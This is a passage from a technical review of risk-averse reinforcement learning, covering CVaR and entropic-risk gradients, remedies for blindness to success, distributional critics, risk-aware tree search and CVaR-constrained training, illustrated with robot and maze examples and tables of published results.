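Let $\psi$ be the policy's parameters and $p_\psi(\tau)$ the probability of episode $\tau$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, the gradient of the average loss is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[X] = \sum_\tau X(\tau)\,\nabla p_\psi(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[X\,\nabla\log p_\psi(\tau)\big].$$

The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only the policy's terms depend on $\psi$:

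$$\nabla\log p_\psi(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla\log \pi_\psi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

A program can therefore calculate the gradient without knowing how the environment works.

For CVaR, the shortest derivation starts from the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression, $\eta + \mathbb{E}[(X-\eta)_+]/\alpha$. At the best threshold the expression is flat in $\eta$, so the program can hold $\eta$ at the VaR while it differentiates with respect to $\psi$. Only the average overshoot remains, and the same identity gives

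$$\nabla\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{X \ge \text{VaR}_\alpha\}\,(X-\text{VaR}_\alpha)\,\nabla\log p_\psi(\tau)\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for episodes in the tail and 0 for all others. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run $N$ episodes with the current policy.
2. Sort the losses and estimate the VaR.
3. For each episode in the tail, multiply its excess over the VaR by the sum of the gradients of its log action probabilities.
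4. Add up the results, divide by $\alpha N$, and move the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

The actions in the worst episodes become less likely, in proportion to how far each loss exceeds the VaR.

Suppose the delivery robot takes the 10-minute route A or, with probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-\psi})$, route B, which loses 500 minutes in 1 percent of runs. At $\alpha = 0.05$ and $q = 0.5$, the VaR is 10 and the gradient is 24.5, so a downhill step lowers $\psi$ and the robot chooses A more often. A batch of 100 runs with one failure gives a gradient estimate of 49. But in the 61 percent of batches with no failure, the worst losses all equal the VaR of 10, so the update is zero.

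The starting point matters too, as it did in the search over thresholds. The CVaR rises as $10 + 98q$ until $q$ reaches about 0.96, then falls as $200 - 100q$. A robot that starts out choosing B on more than 96 percent of runs will therefore move towards B, the worse policy. Training on the average first, a common way to give a policy a head start, would put the robot in that range.

### One useful episode in a hundred

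With 100 episodes and $\alpha = 0.01$, a single episode determines the update, weighted by the gap between the largest loss and the second largest. Even that depends on how the program defines a quantile. Under the definition that *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) uses for returns, the estimated VaR would be the worst episode's loss, so that episode's excess would be zero and the robot would learn nothing from the batch.

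*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calls $\alpha N$ the effective sample size of the CVaR gradient, where $N$ is the number of episodes run and $\alpha$ is the fraction in the tail. A smaller $\alpha$ leaves fewer episodes for estimating the gradient, but the true gradient does not automatically shrink with $\alpha$, so the noise grows relative to the signal. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a program has to run 10,000 episodes to base each update on 100 tail episodes.

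Importance sampling can recover much of this loss, and Tamar and colleagues built it into their estimator. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if episodes could be drawn directly from the tail and the VaR were known, the variance of the gradient would fall to at most $\alpha$ times its ordinary value, which is at least a hundredfold reduction at the 1 percent level. Pérez Mendoza and Godin address the same scarcity by extrapolating from a fitted tail.

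### Blindness to success

More data does not solve the second problem. In the *Guarded Maze*, a simulated task from Greenberg and colleagues, an agent loses one point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching a target. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20 percent of episodes, a guard takes 32 points on average. Averaged over all crossings, the guard takes only 6.4 points, so the short path has the best average score. In the worst 5 percent of crossings, the guard takes about 76 points on average, so at $\alpha = 0.05$ the agent should take the longer path.

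An agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient never learned to take the long path. At some points in training it took that path in up to half of a batch, but none of those episodes fell in the worst 5 percent, so the method discarded these examples of the right strategy. Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success*. In most updates the tail consisted entirely of episodes in which the agent wandered until time ran out, each with a loss of exactly 32. Every tail loss therefore equaled the VaR, and all the excesses were zero.

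They also prove how hard it is to escape. If a share $\beta$ of the policy's worst outcomes have the same loss, and $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the probability of escaping within $n$ more updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and 400 episodes per update, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches lower this bound further because they estimate the VaR more accurately, so the estimate is more likely to fall on the plateau.

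Earlier analyses overlooked this problem because they assumed continuous losses, for which exact ties have probability zero. Adding a little noise to the step penalties in the maze would restore a non-zero gradient, but that gradient would mostly teach the agent to reduce its loss by a fraction of a point in episodes that still fail.

### Tightening the tail level while sampling harder conditions

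Greenberg and colleagues proposed a two-part remedy called CeSoR. The first part starts with the average and tightens the tail level in a straight line. At update $m$ of $M$, the level is

$$\alpha_m = \max\left(\alpha,\; 1-(1-\alpha)\frac{m}{0.8M}\right).$$

In the maze, training runs for 250 updates, and the level falls to 0.525 at update 100 and 0.05 at update 200. Nearly every episode counts toward the early updates, so the agent can learn to reach the target.

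The second part, a sampler, changes the agent's training conditions by controlling how often the guard appears and how much he charges. After each batch, it shifts both settings towards their values in the worst episodes, then weights the new episodes to correct for the shift. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original conditions, in case the source of danger changes as the agent learns.

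In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when the sampler and the schedule were used together. With the sampler alone, it was as blind as before, and with the schedule alone, it learned the short path. The schedule alone also fails for the delivery robot, because training on the average takes it to B and the later tail training keeps it there.

It is less obvious why harder conditions should make early training more cautious, since exact weights would cancel the shift on average. Part of the reason is probably that Greenberg and colleagues limit each weight to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability, which leaves the most heavily oversampled conditions overrepresented.

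A second test of CeSoR used a driving game at $\alpha = 0.01$, in which the agent follows an erratic car that brakes hard in about 4 percent of episodes. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28 percent lower than that of the baselines, and it avoided the rare accidents that occurred under training on the average. The standard CVaR gradient, though meant to improve CVaR, did worse on it than training on the average did. In a third task, allocating servers to user requests, the standard method kept eight servers running at all times, while CeSoR kept five and added more at peak load.

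These were small experiments. The policies had at most one middle layer, of 16 or 32 artificial neurons, and each task took a few hours on an eight-core computer. CeSoR also requires control over the training conditions, which is possible in a simulator but mostly not on a real street.

*ACReL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) takes the idea of harder conditions further by training an adversary that changes the transition probabilities during each episode. The adversary's budget is $1/\alpha$, the cap that CVaR places on reweighting. The agent doesn't observe the remaining budget, so it cannot react to the adversary's choices. This avoids the error in the planning method of Chow and colleagues. In experiments, ACReL matched an existing risk-averse method, but its guarantee requires access to the transition probabilities, which is even more than CeSoR needs.

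### Mixing in a policy trained on the average

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that a driver needs to be cautious at a junction but can drive normally on an empty road. Their policy blends two others:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = w(s)\,\pi'(a \mid s) + \big(1-w(s)\big)\,\pi^n(a \mid s).$$

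The program trains $\pi^n$ on the average loss using every recorded episode. It trains $\pi'$ and the weight $w(s)$ with the CVaR gradient. Because $\pi^n$ already reaches the goal, the worst episodes are no longer identical failures.

In a $6 \times 6$ maze at $\alpha = 0.1$, the plain CVaR gradient learned nothing useful, while the mixture learned the longer, safer path. Luo and colleagues had given the mixture the policy with the lowest average loss in advance. In the other tasks, which included a simulated moon lander and three simulated robots, the program had to learn that component itself. Two walking robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, stayed near their starting point when trained with the plain method, but walked away from a region with noisy rewards when trained with the mixture.

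The approach depends on the cautious and ordinary policies taking the same actions in most states. If a robot must slow down everywhere because its brakes are weak, a policy trained to maximize average return is a poor component for the cautious policy.

### Fixing the threshold

Return capping, from Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keeps every episode but stops rewarding improvement past a certain point. In terms of losses, the program minimises $\mathbb{E}[\max(X, C)]$, so every loss below the cap $C$ counts as $C$. Since

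$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X,C)] = C + \mathbb{E}[(X-C)_+],$$

this is the Rockafellar–Uryasev problem with a fixed threshold. Mead and colleagues prove that if $C$ is the VaR of the best policy, minimising the capped loss gives the lowest CVaR.

The standard method measures losses against the current policy's VaR. In the maze, this is 32, the loss from wandering, so the method can't distinguish wandering from any better outcome. With a fixed threshold of 20, wandering still counts as 32 but any better outcome counts as 20, so the program can learn from the difference.

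Nobody knows the best policy's VaR in advance, so the program starts with a cap based on a very conservative policy, such as one that does nothing. After each update, it moves the cap part of the way towards the current VaR. A poor cap can make the program choose the wrong policy. For example, a delivery robot that already takes B on nearly every run has a VaR of 0, so its cap would move towards 0, where B wrongly looks better than A.

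Mead and colleagues tested return capping on a betting game, a road-navigation task and two versions of the Guarded Maze. In the betting game, a player starts with 16 tokens and wins each of six bets with probability 0.8. Betting everything each time gives the highest average, about 268 tokens, but leaves the player with nothing in 74 percent of games. They compared return capping with the plain CVaR gradient, training on the average, and a CVaR version of *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard method that limits how far one update can change the policy. They report that return capping consistently performed better for the same number of steps in the environment.

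### Charging each step for its share of the overshoot

The budget method of Bäuerle and Ott charges the agent only at the end of the episode. An agent that learns by trial and error then gets no hint about which of its hundred actions caused the overshoot. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, charge each step for the overshoot it adds. With a budget of $b$ left and a loss of $c$, the charge is

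$$(c-b)_+ - (-b)_+.$$

If the budget is 3 and the losses are 2, 2 and 1, the charges are 0, 1 and 1, compared with 0, 0 and 2 under the old method. Both sets of charges add up to 2, so the best policy is the same.

The change also fixes a defect in the old equation, whose only bounded solution in tasks without a fixed end gives every state a value of zero. A learning program that starts from bounded estimates could settle on that solution and rate all actions as equally good. Muni and colleagues prove that the only bounded solution to their equation is the correct one.

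Without discounting, Muni and colleagues use the same charge that return capping uses to spread the capped loss over an episode, but the two methods set the threshold differently. Mead and colleagues estimate one cap during training. Muni and colleagues learn the best action for every budget on a grid and then pick the best starting budget, so one training run covers every tail level.

Muni and colleagues use a form of *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action and doesn't need the CVaR gradient. They tested it on one simulated grid, where a robot loses 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater. Across ten runs with 5,000 budget levels, the learned policies entered fewer craters as $\alpha$ fell, and at small $\alpha$ they had a better CVaR than a policy trained on the average. They didn't compare the method with any other CVaR method, and a table with 5,000 entries for every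 state and action would be too large for a robot with a camera.

### Adding quantile gradients

CVaR is the average of VaR over the tail, and VaR can be planned backwards from the end of an episode. Luo and Delage (2026) use this property in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, so that a program can learn about VaR from every step of every episode.

A second network predicts the quantiles of the remaining loss in each state. For each episode, the program draws a level between 0 and $\alpha$, then adjusts it at every step to account for the losses so far. It compares the loss after each action with the predicted quantile at that level. In the simplest version, at a level of 0.1, the action scores $+0.1$ if the loss is no worse than predicted and $-0.9$ if it is worse. Successful episodes therefore affect training, though less than failures do. The program blends the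 gradient from these scores with the ordinary CVaR gradient and can phase out the score-based gradient towards the end of training.

Luo and Delage compared their method with the earlier ones on three simulated tasks. One of the earlier methods, predictive CVaR, estimates the chance that an episode will end in the tail and weights each step's reward by that chance. The table summarises the methods' learning curves, averaged over ten runs.

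| Method | Maze, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Moon lander, $\alpha = 0.2$ | Balancing a pole, $\alpha = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CVaR gradient | Fails | Learns slowly | Learns slowly, but avoids the risky region |
| Predictive CVaR (2024) | Improves, then fails | Fails | High return, but often enters the risky region |
| Mixture (2024) | Not tested | Slightly better than plain | Faster than plain, slower than the rest |
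| Return capping (2025) | High return, safe path only in some runs | High return, but less consistent in landing on the safe side | High return, but often enters the risky region |
| Quantile gradients (2026) | Quickly learns the safe path | High return, nearly always lands on the safe side | High return, avoids the risky region |

Return capping fell short in the maze even though Luo and Delage gave it the correct cap. But they ran most methods in the same simplified form with only 20 episodes per update, which leaves two tail episodes in the maze and four in the other tasks. The original return capping reuses its data through PPO, and the mixture paper used 30 or 50 episodes per update in these tasks. The comparison therefore tells us more about how the methods perform with very small batches than about how well each can perform at its best.

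The tasks are also easier than they look, because the risky region in the moon lander and pole-balancing tasks adds noise that averages zero, so avoiding it lowers the average return little or not at all. The tests therefore show whether a method detects the noise, but not whether it makes a sensible trade between average and tail returns, which is the main reason to use CVaR. Luo and Delage left out HalfCheetah and Ant, where the mixture had looked strongest, because they found that policies could earn high returns while wandering near the start. Luo and Delage also leave open whether their quantile update converges from an arbitrary starting policy.

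Most of these policies choose actions based only on the current state, although the best CVaR policy may depend on the losses so far in the episode. Return capping adds the running total of those losses to the state, and reward redistribution requires the state to include it.

*CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (Jeong and Hong, 2026) trains a policy to choose when to exercise an option that pays according to the highest of several share prices. Exercising the option doesn't affect the prices, so the program can calculate what every other exercise date would have paid on the same price path. This reveals good alternatives even when the chosen date turned out badly. In 24 option set-ups, combining this calculation with a gradually tightened tail level gave a higher average CVaR and a shorter training time than the plain gradient, the mixture, predictive CVaR, return capping and quantile gradients.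 The method can't be used for a robot, because a robot's actions change what happens next.

All the gains described here come from simulated tasks, most of them small, and most comparisons between the methods come from the paper introducing the newest one. The two parts of CeSoR and the fixed threshold have the clearest explanations for why they help. No common benchmark yet shows which remedy to use when a robot has many sensors and real failures are expensive.

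### The gradient of entropic risk

Entropic risk has no threshold, so every episode contributes to its gradient. Differentiating $\frac{1}{\theta}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta X}]$ gives

$$\nabla\,\text{Ent}_\theta(X) = \frac{1}{\theta}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta X}\,\nabla\log p_\psi(\tau)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta X}\big]}.$$

The adversary in entropic risk would choose the weights $e^{\theta X}/\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta X}]$. In the Guarded Maze, an episode that reaches the target gets a lower weight than one that doesn't, so the program can learn from this difference even if most episodes fail in the same way.

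Estimates of the entropic gradient are noisy. For the delivery robot at $q = 0.5$ and $\theta = 0.01$, with 100 runs divided equally between the routes, the true gradient is about 19, which favours A. A batch with one failure gives an estimate of 28, but a batch without failures gives $-2.5$, because B's delays of 0 then look better than A's delays of 10. In the 61 percent of batches without failures, the CVaR gradient leaves the policy unchanged, while the entropic gradient moves it slightly in the wrong direction.

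Heavier exponential weights also waste data, though more gradually than a tail cut-off does. If delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, 100 episodes carry about as much information as 94 equally weighted ones at $\theta = 0.02$, 56 at $\theta = 0.04$ and 8 at $\theta = 0.049$. At $\theta = 0.05$ and above, the weights have infinite variance, as in the plug-in estimate, so a value of $\theta$ can be mathematically sound but impossible to train with.

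*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) describes a simpler update that leaves out the denominator. On average, it points in the same direction as the update with the denominator, but its size depends on the level of the losses. At $\theta = 0.01$, adding a fixed delay of 500 minutes to every run would multiply each step by 148 without changing which route is better, so the designer would have to retune the step size.

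*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) identifies the high variance of these episode-based estimates as a central difficulty. It derives one gradient formula for policies that choose actions at random and another for policies that always choose the same action in a given state. The first formula weights states by how often they would occur if both the environment and the policy were tilted towards the outcomes that entropic risk emphasises. The second needs no tilted policy, so there is one less quantity to estimate.

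## What do learned loss distributions and tail-cost limits add?

The CVaR gradient discards most episodes and uses the total loss of each remaining one. A *distributional critic* can learn from every step of every episode. It predicts the full distribution of future loss after each action, and the agent can calculate each action's CVaR from that prediction.

### Learning the quantiles of future loss

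*Quantile regression* is a common way to train such a critic. Let $v$ be the network's prediction of the loss that a run exceeds with probability $u$. After each run, the program raises $v$ by $1-u$ steps if the loss was higher than $v$, and lowers it by $u$ steps if the loss was lower. These moves balance when

$$(1-u)\,P(X>v) = u\,P(X<v),$$

which, for a continuous loss, makes $v$ the VaR at level $u$.

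Rare failures make this slow. For policy B, which loses 500 minutes in 1 percent of runs, the correct prediction at $u = 0.005$ is 500. If the prediction starts at 0, then on average one run in every 100 raises it by 0.995 steps and the other 99 lower it by 0.005 steps each, for a net gain of half a step per 100 runs. With steps of one minute, the prediction takes about 100,000 runs to reach 500.

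The program can learn before an episode ends by comparing the predicted loss distribution for a state and action with the immediate loss plus the predicted distribution for the next state. The Bellman equation relates average losses in the same way.

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) makes the level $u$ an input to the network, so a single network can predict any quantile, whereas an earlier method used a fixed set of levels. To choose an action by CVaR, the agent draws several levels at random between 0 and $\alpha$, averages the predicted losses at those levels, and takes the action with the lowest average. Drawing the levels from a different distribution gives other spectral measures.

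This works for a few actions, such as the buttons of an Atari game. But a steering angle can take infinitely many values, and *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) points out that an agent can't sample quantiles for each one. Methods for continuous actions therefore train a separate policy network using the critic's predictions.

### Why choosing by CVaR at every step goes wrong

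In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, Lim and Malik (2022) proved that this rule can miss both the best static CVaR and the best nested CVaR, even when the best policy depends only on the current state. Two delivery tasks at $\alpha = 0.05$, modeled on their counterexamples, show how this happens.

In the first task, the robot finds its road closed on 10 percent of trips and otherwise arrives on time. At a closure it can cross an icy yard, where it loses 500 minutes with probability 0.1, or take a detour of 300 minutes. Calculated at the closure, the CVaR of crossing the yard is 500, so the robot takes the detour. Over all trips, however, the detour gives a loss of 300 with probability 0.1, for a static CVaR of 300, while crossing the yard gives a loss of 500 with probability 0.01, for a static CVaR of 100. The detour also has a higher average loss, 30 minutes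 instead of 5.

In the second task, the robot chooses at the start between a guaranteed delay of 200 minutes and a route with two icy patches. It slips on each patch with probability 0.1 and loses 500 minutes only if it slips on both. The critic predicts a loss of 500 minutes with probability 0.01, so the icy route has a CVaR of 100 and the robot takes it. But the nested CVaR of that route is 500, so a planner using nested CVaR would accept the guaranteed delay.

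The rule uses the distribution of the total remaining loss, as static risk does, but restarts from the same $\alpha$ in every state, as nested risk does. Muni and colleagues list five earlier papers whose methods have this flaw, including the one on implicit quantile networks.

Lim and Malik's correction carries a threshold through the episode, like the budget of Bäuerle and Ott, but uses the critic's predictions to calculate the overshoot:

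1. In the starting state, choose the action with the lowest predicted CVaR, and set $\eta$ to the VaR of its predicted loss.
2. After a step with loss $c$, replace $\eta$ with $(\eta-c)/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.
3. In the new state, choose the action with the lowest predicted average overshoot, $\mathbb{E}[(Z-\eta)_+]$, where $Z$ is the remaining loss.

In the first task, a critic that has learned the distribution for crossing the yard gives a starting threshold of 0. At a closure, the average overshoot above that threshold is 50 for the yard and 300 for the detour, so the robot crosses the yard. A critic trained on a robot that takes the detour gives a threshold of 300 instead. The average overshoot is then 20 for the yard and 0 for the detour, so the robot keeps taking the detour.

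Lim and Malik prove that the corrected rule follows the best policy if that policy is unique and depends only on the current state, and the critic has already learned its distribution. They leave open whether training converges to that policy from any starting point. In small tasks with known solutions, they saw training converge to the best policy, sometimes even when that policy changed over time.

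### Spectral measures of the total loss

Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, extend distributional critics to static spectral measures. They add the loss so far and the accumulated discount to the state, so the best policy no longer has to depend on the original state alone. For a weighted sum of CVaRs at levels $\alpha_i$ with weights $w_i$, the program minimises the average of

$$h(x) = \sum_i w_i\left(\eta_i + \frac{(x-\eta_i)_+}{\alpha_i}\right),$$

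where $x$ is the total loss. It takes the thresholds $\eta_i$ from the predicted distribution in the starting state, trains the policy with those thresholds fixed, and then updates them. If each round of training finds the best policy for its thresholds, the risk never gets worse from one round to the next. The process can still settle on a poor policy, such as the 300-minute detour. With a single CVaR, a program can search over every starting threshold, but Moghimi and Ku consider the same search impractical for a general spectral measure.

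The critic also shows how the tail level changes from step to step. In one of Moghimi and Ku's examples, the measure puts 70 percent of its weight on the worst 40 percent of outcomes and 30 percent on the worst 80 percent. One step later, these tails have shrunk to the worst 25 and 70 percent in the more favourable of two states, and grown to about 50 and 87 percent in the other. Moghimi and Ku use these levels only to explain the policy, because choosing actions by them would repeat the error that Hau and colleagues found.

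The method was tested on simulated trading and on a moon lander in gusty wind. The table gives the average return over all episodes and over the worst 20 percent, so higher values are better.

| Training objective | Trading, all | Trading, worst 20% | Lander, all | Lander, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, standard critic | 1.40 | −1.76 | 32.7 | −24.8 |
| CVaR applied afresh at each step | 0.40 | −0.17 | 18.5 | −18.8 |
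| Static CVaR | 0.56 | −0.21 | 22.3 | −13.5 |
| Half average, half static CVaR | 1.11 | −0.68 | 31.7 | −2.9 |

In trading, the flawed rule did about as well as static CVaR in the worst 20 percent of episodes but earned less overall. On the lander, the mixed objective did best in the tail. Even when trained on the average alone, Moghimi and Ku's method scored −8.1 in the tail, better than training on CVaR. They suggest blindness to success as a reason. But the lander results come from five training runs, and the standard deviations between runs in the last column range from 15 to 32 points, so the ranking could easily change with more runs.

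### Searching a tree for the safer move

*Monte Carlo tree search*, the planning method in AlphaGo, simulates many possible continuations before each move and usually records only the average result of each action. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces two algorithms that record a distribution instead. CATSO counts results on a grid of values, while PATSO stores the observed results themselves and merges the closest pair when it runs out of space.

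To pick an action to simulate, both algorithms randomly draw a distribution that is plausible given the results so far, calculate its CVaR, and add a bonus for actions they have rarely tried. They pass CVaRs up the tree, so the search objective is nested CVaR. For trees of fixed depth, Trinh and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated value shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, apart from errors due to the grid or to merging.

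They compared the algorithms with UCT, a standard tree search that maximises average return, on five small tasks. Each entry below gives the average return in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, then the number of catastrophes per 200 episodes, averaged over 50 repetitions.

| Task | $\alpha$ | UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure hunt | 0.25 | −10.0; 119.8 | 2.0; 0 | 2.0; 0 |
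| Road network | 0.05 | −31.7; 2.8 | −31.4; 3.4 | −28.2; 0 |
| Path beside a cliff | 0.05 | −14.6; 8.1 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 |
| Betting game | 0.25 | −16.0; 21.1 | −5.6; 2.0 | −13.7; 8.5 |
| Guarded Maze | 0.25 | −0.13; 61.7 | −0.04; 1.3 | −0.04; 0 |

PATSO reduced catastrophes in every task. CATSO reduced them in four, but had slightly more than UCT on the road network, even though it estimated the nested CVaR there more accurately than any other planner. The returns in the table measure static CVaR, so accurately estimating nested CVaR, which is the search's own target, doesn't guarantee a good score.

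This safety can lower the average reward, as it did in the treasure hunt. UCT took a gamble that wins 500 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 10, for an average of 194, while CATSO and PATSO took a certain 2. A loss of 10 counts as a catastrophe in this task, but few people would give up 192 on average to avoid it.

The failures are also fairly common. UCT's catastrophe rate ranges from 1.4 to 60 percent, so the tests don't show whether the search would find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. They don't compare the new algorithms with other risk-averse planners either, because all the competing planners maximise the average.

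### Putting a limit on tail cost

A designer can also keep the average as the objective and limit the tail. If $R$ is the total reward of an episode, $C$ a separate cost such as damage, and $d$ the limit, the problem is

$$\max_\psi\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d,$$

where $\psi$ stands for the policy's parameters. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and their co-authors developed gradient methods for CVaR limits in work published from 2014 to 2017. The usual approach adds a price $\lambda \ge 0$, the *Lagrange multiplier*, for each unit of CVaR above the limit:

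$$L(\psi,\eta,\lambda) = -\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda\left(\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)_+\big] - d\right).$$

The program lowers $L$ by adjusting the policy and the threshold $\eta$, and raises it by adjusting the multiplier. After each batch, with a step size $k$,

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\; \lambda + k\left(\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha(C) - d\right)\right\}.$$

The price rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while it has room to spare.

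Suppose the delivery robot should minimise its average delay while keeping the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ at or below 40 minutes. Policy A always has a delay of 10 minutes, while policy B has an average delay of 5 minutes and a CVaR of 100 minutes. At $\lambda = 0.05$, B has the lower $L$, 8.0 against 8.5, so the robot chooses B. B's CVaR is 60 minutes above the limit, so the multiplier $\lambda$ rises. At $\lambda = 0.06$, A has the lower $L$, 8.2 against 8.6, so the robot switches to A. A's CVaR is 30 minutes below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls.

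The best permitted policy takes B on about 31 percent of trips and has an average delay of 8.5 minutes. No value of $\lambda$ makes this mixture minimize $L$, because mixing two policies can raise the CVaR above the weighted average of their CVaRs. The program therefore switches between always taking A and always taking B, and it breaks the limit whenever it always takes B.

### What happened in the robot simulations

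*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) combines this method with PPO in an algorithm called CPPO. CPPO limits the lower tail of the return rather than a separate cost. It is meant to produce a policy that still works when the robot's mass or sensor readings differ from those in training.

The table gives average returns in five simulated movement tasks over ten training runs. It includes an earlier CVaR-limited method (PG-CMDP) and the plain policy gradient.

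| Task | Plain gradient | PG-CMDP | PPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 13 | 7 | 3,372 | 3,515 |
| HalfCheetah | 897 | 929 | 3,245 | 3,681 |
| Walker2d | 629 | 597 | 2,946 | 3,194 |
| Swimmer | 48 | 55 | 122 | 183 |
| Hopper | 888 | 1,039 | 2,726 | 3,145 |

CPPO's large lead over PG-CMDP comes mostly from using PPO, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge. Against PPO itself, a fairer comparison, the gain ranges from 4 percent on Ant to 50 percent on Swimmer. On HalfCheetah, the gain of 435 is less than half the standard deviation between runs. CPPO also held up better under changed mass and noisy sensors, especially on Swimmer and Hopper.

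These results provide little evidence about compliance with a safety limit, because Ying and colleagues report returns and not violations. The program also resets their limit after each batch to the average return of that batch's worst episodes, using a larger share of episodes than the constraint does. If the constraint covers the worst 5 percent, for example, those episodes might have to match the average of the previous batch's worst 10 percent. This pushes returns in the worst episodes upwards, but the limit isn't based on a decision about what level of harm is acceptable.

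Later work has changed both the risk measure and the planner. Moghimi and Ku describe a 2024 method by Kim and colleagues that puts limits on static spectral risk measures but requires a lot of computation. Trinh and colleagues describe a 2025 tree search by Zhang, Ghosh and Lan that maximises average reward under a limit on the static CVaR of total cost, with probabilistic guarantees for the tail.

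### Choosing a limit or a weight

When the cost is the negative of the reward, fixing the multiplier $\lambda$ turns the constrained problem into a weighted sum of average and CVaR. The half-and-half objective on the moon lander corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. With a constraint, the designer chooses the limit and the program searches for the weight. A hospital may find it easier to say how late a delivery of blood can be than to decide how many minutes of average delay a minute of CVaR is worth. When cost and reward have different units, such as damage and minutes, the designer also doesn't have to convert one into the other.

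If every failure loses the same amount of time and successful runs lose none, a limit on CVaR is equivalent to a limit on the failure rate. When each failure loses 500 minutes, a CVaR limit of $d = 40$ minutes at $\alpha = 0.05$ allows at most 0.4 percent of runs to fail. A limit of 2 minutes on the average time lost per run would allow the same failure rate, and the program could estimate that average without a threshold.

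A limit can be impossible to meet. If the operator sets a CVaR limit of 5 minutes and the robot has only A and B, the multiplier grows without bound. The program gives less and less weight to the average and approaches the policy with the lowest CVaR it can find. A weighted objective always has a solution, but the operator has to check separately whether its CVaR is acceptable.

The multiplier method doesn't prevent violations during training, because the multiplier rises only after the estimated CVaR has exceeded the limit. If B happens not to fail in a batch, the multiplier drops even though B's true CVaR is far above the limit. This training therefore belongs in a simulator unless a separate safeguard blocks dangerous actions.

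### When the predicted tail is wrong

A critic can be accurate on average but wrong about the tail. Trinh and colleagues use the general bound that if the predicted and true quantiles differ by $\varepsilon$ on average, the CVaR can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon/\alpha$. Suppose B's failures cause 500-minute delays, but a critic predicts 400. The average gap is one minute, but at $\alpha = 0.05$ the predicted CVaR is 80 minutes instead of 100. An agent choosing between B and a guaranteed 90-minute delay would wrongly choose B.

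A critic with a fixed set of quantiles can miss failures entirely. With 32 evenly spaced levels, the highest quantile is the loss that 1.6 percent of runs exceed. B fails in only 1 percent of runs, so the correct prediction for every quantile is 0, and the predicted CVaR is also 0. Implicit quantile networks can represent the failure because they have no fixed levels, but they still need enough failures to learn from.

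Choosing the action with the lowest predicted CVaR also favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates, and the program then uses those predictions as targets for earlier states. More experience with such an action can correct the error. If the critic overestimates an action's risk, the agent may avoid that action and never collect the data that could correct the estimate.

Coache and Jaimungal (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures*, guard against such errors by evaluating nested risk under the worst distribution close to the predicted one. They measure distance by the root-mean-square gap between the two distributions' quantiles. The worst distribution within a distance $\varepsilon$ has a CVaR exactly $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\alpha}$ higher than the predicted one. At $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 10$ minutes, this adds about 45 minutes to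 every action's CVaR, so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

Coache and Jaimungal therefore also study a smaller set of only those distributions with the same mean and variance as the prediction. Policy A's loss is certain, so its CVaR stays at 10, while B's rises. But if the critic's training data include no failures of B and it predicts a certain loss of 0, the set contains only that prediction, and the correction leaves B's estimated CVaR at 0.

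## Have risk-averse policies reduced failures in robots, driving, medicine and trading?

Risk-averse policies have reduced failures in several simulations, but there is little evidence from physical systems. The clearest physical result comes from 45 trials of a four-legged robot on a step-climbing task. The robot failed less often on its cautious setting, mostly because it did not try to climb.

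### Coherent measures for robots

Engineers usually handle a robot's risk with rules of thumb. Akella and colleagues give the example of shrinking the area a robot may cross by a margin taken from past experiments. If the margin is too small, the robot may get trapped, and if the margin is too large, it wastes time on detours.

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017), Majumdar and Pavone argued that robots should use risk measures that satisfy the four axioms of coherence and two further conditions. The first is that if two losses always rise and fall together, the risk of their total should equal the sum of their separate risks, because neither can offset the other. The second is that two losses with the same distribution should have the same risk. CVaR meets all six conditions. VaR fails subadditivity, one of the coherence axioms, and EVaR fails the condition on losses that move together.

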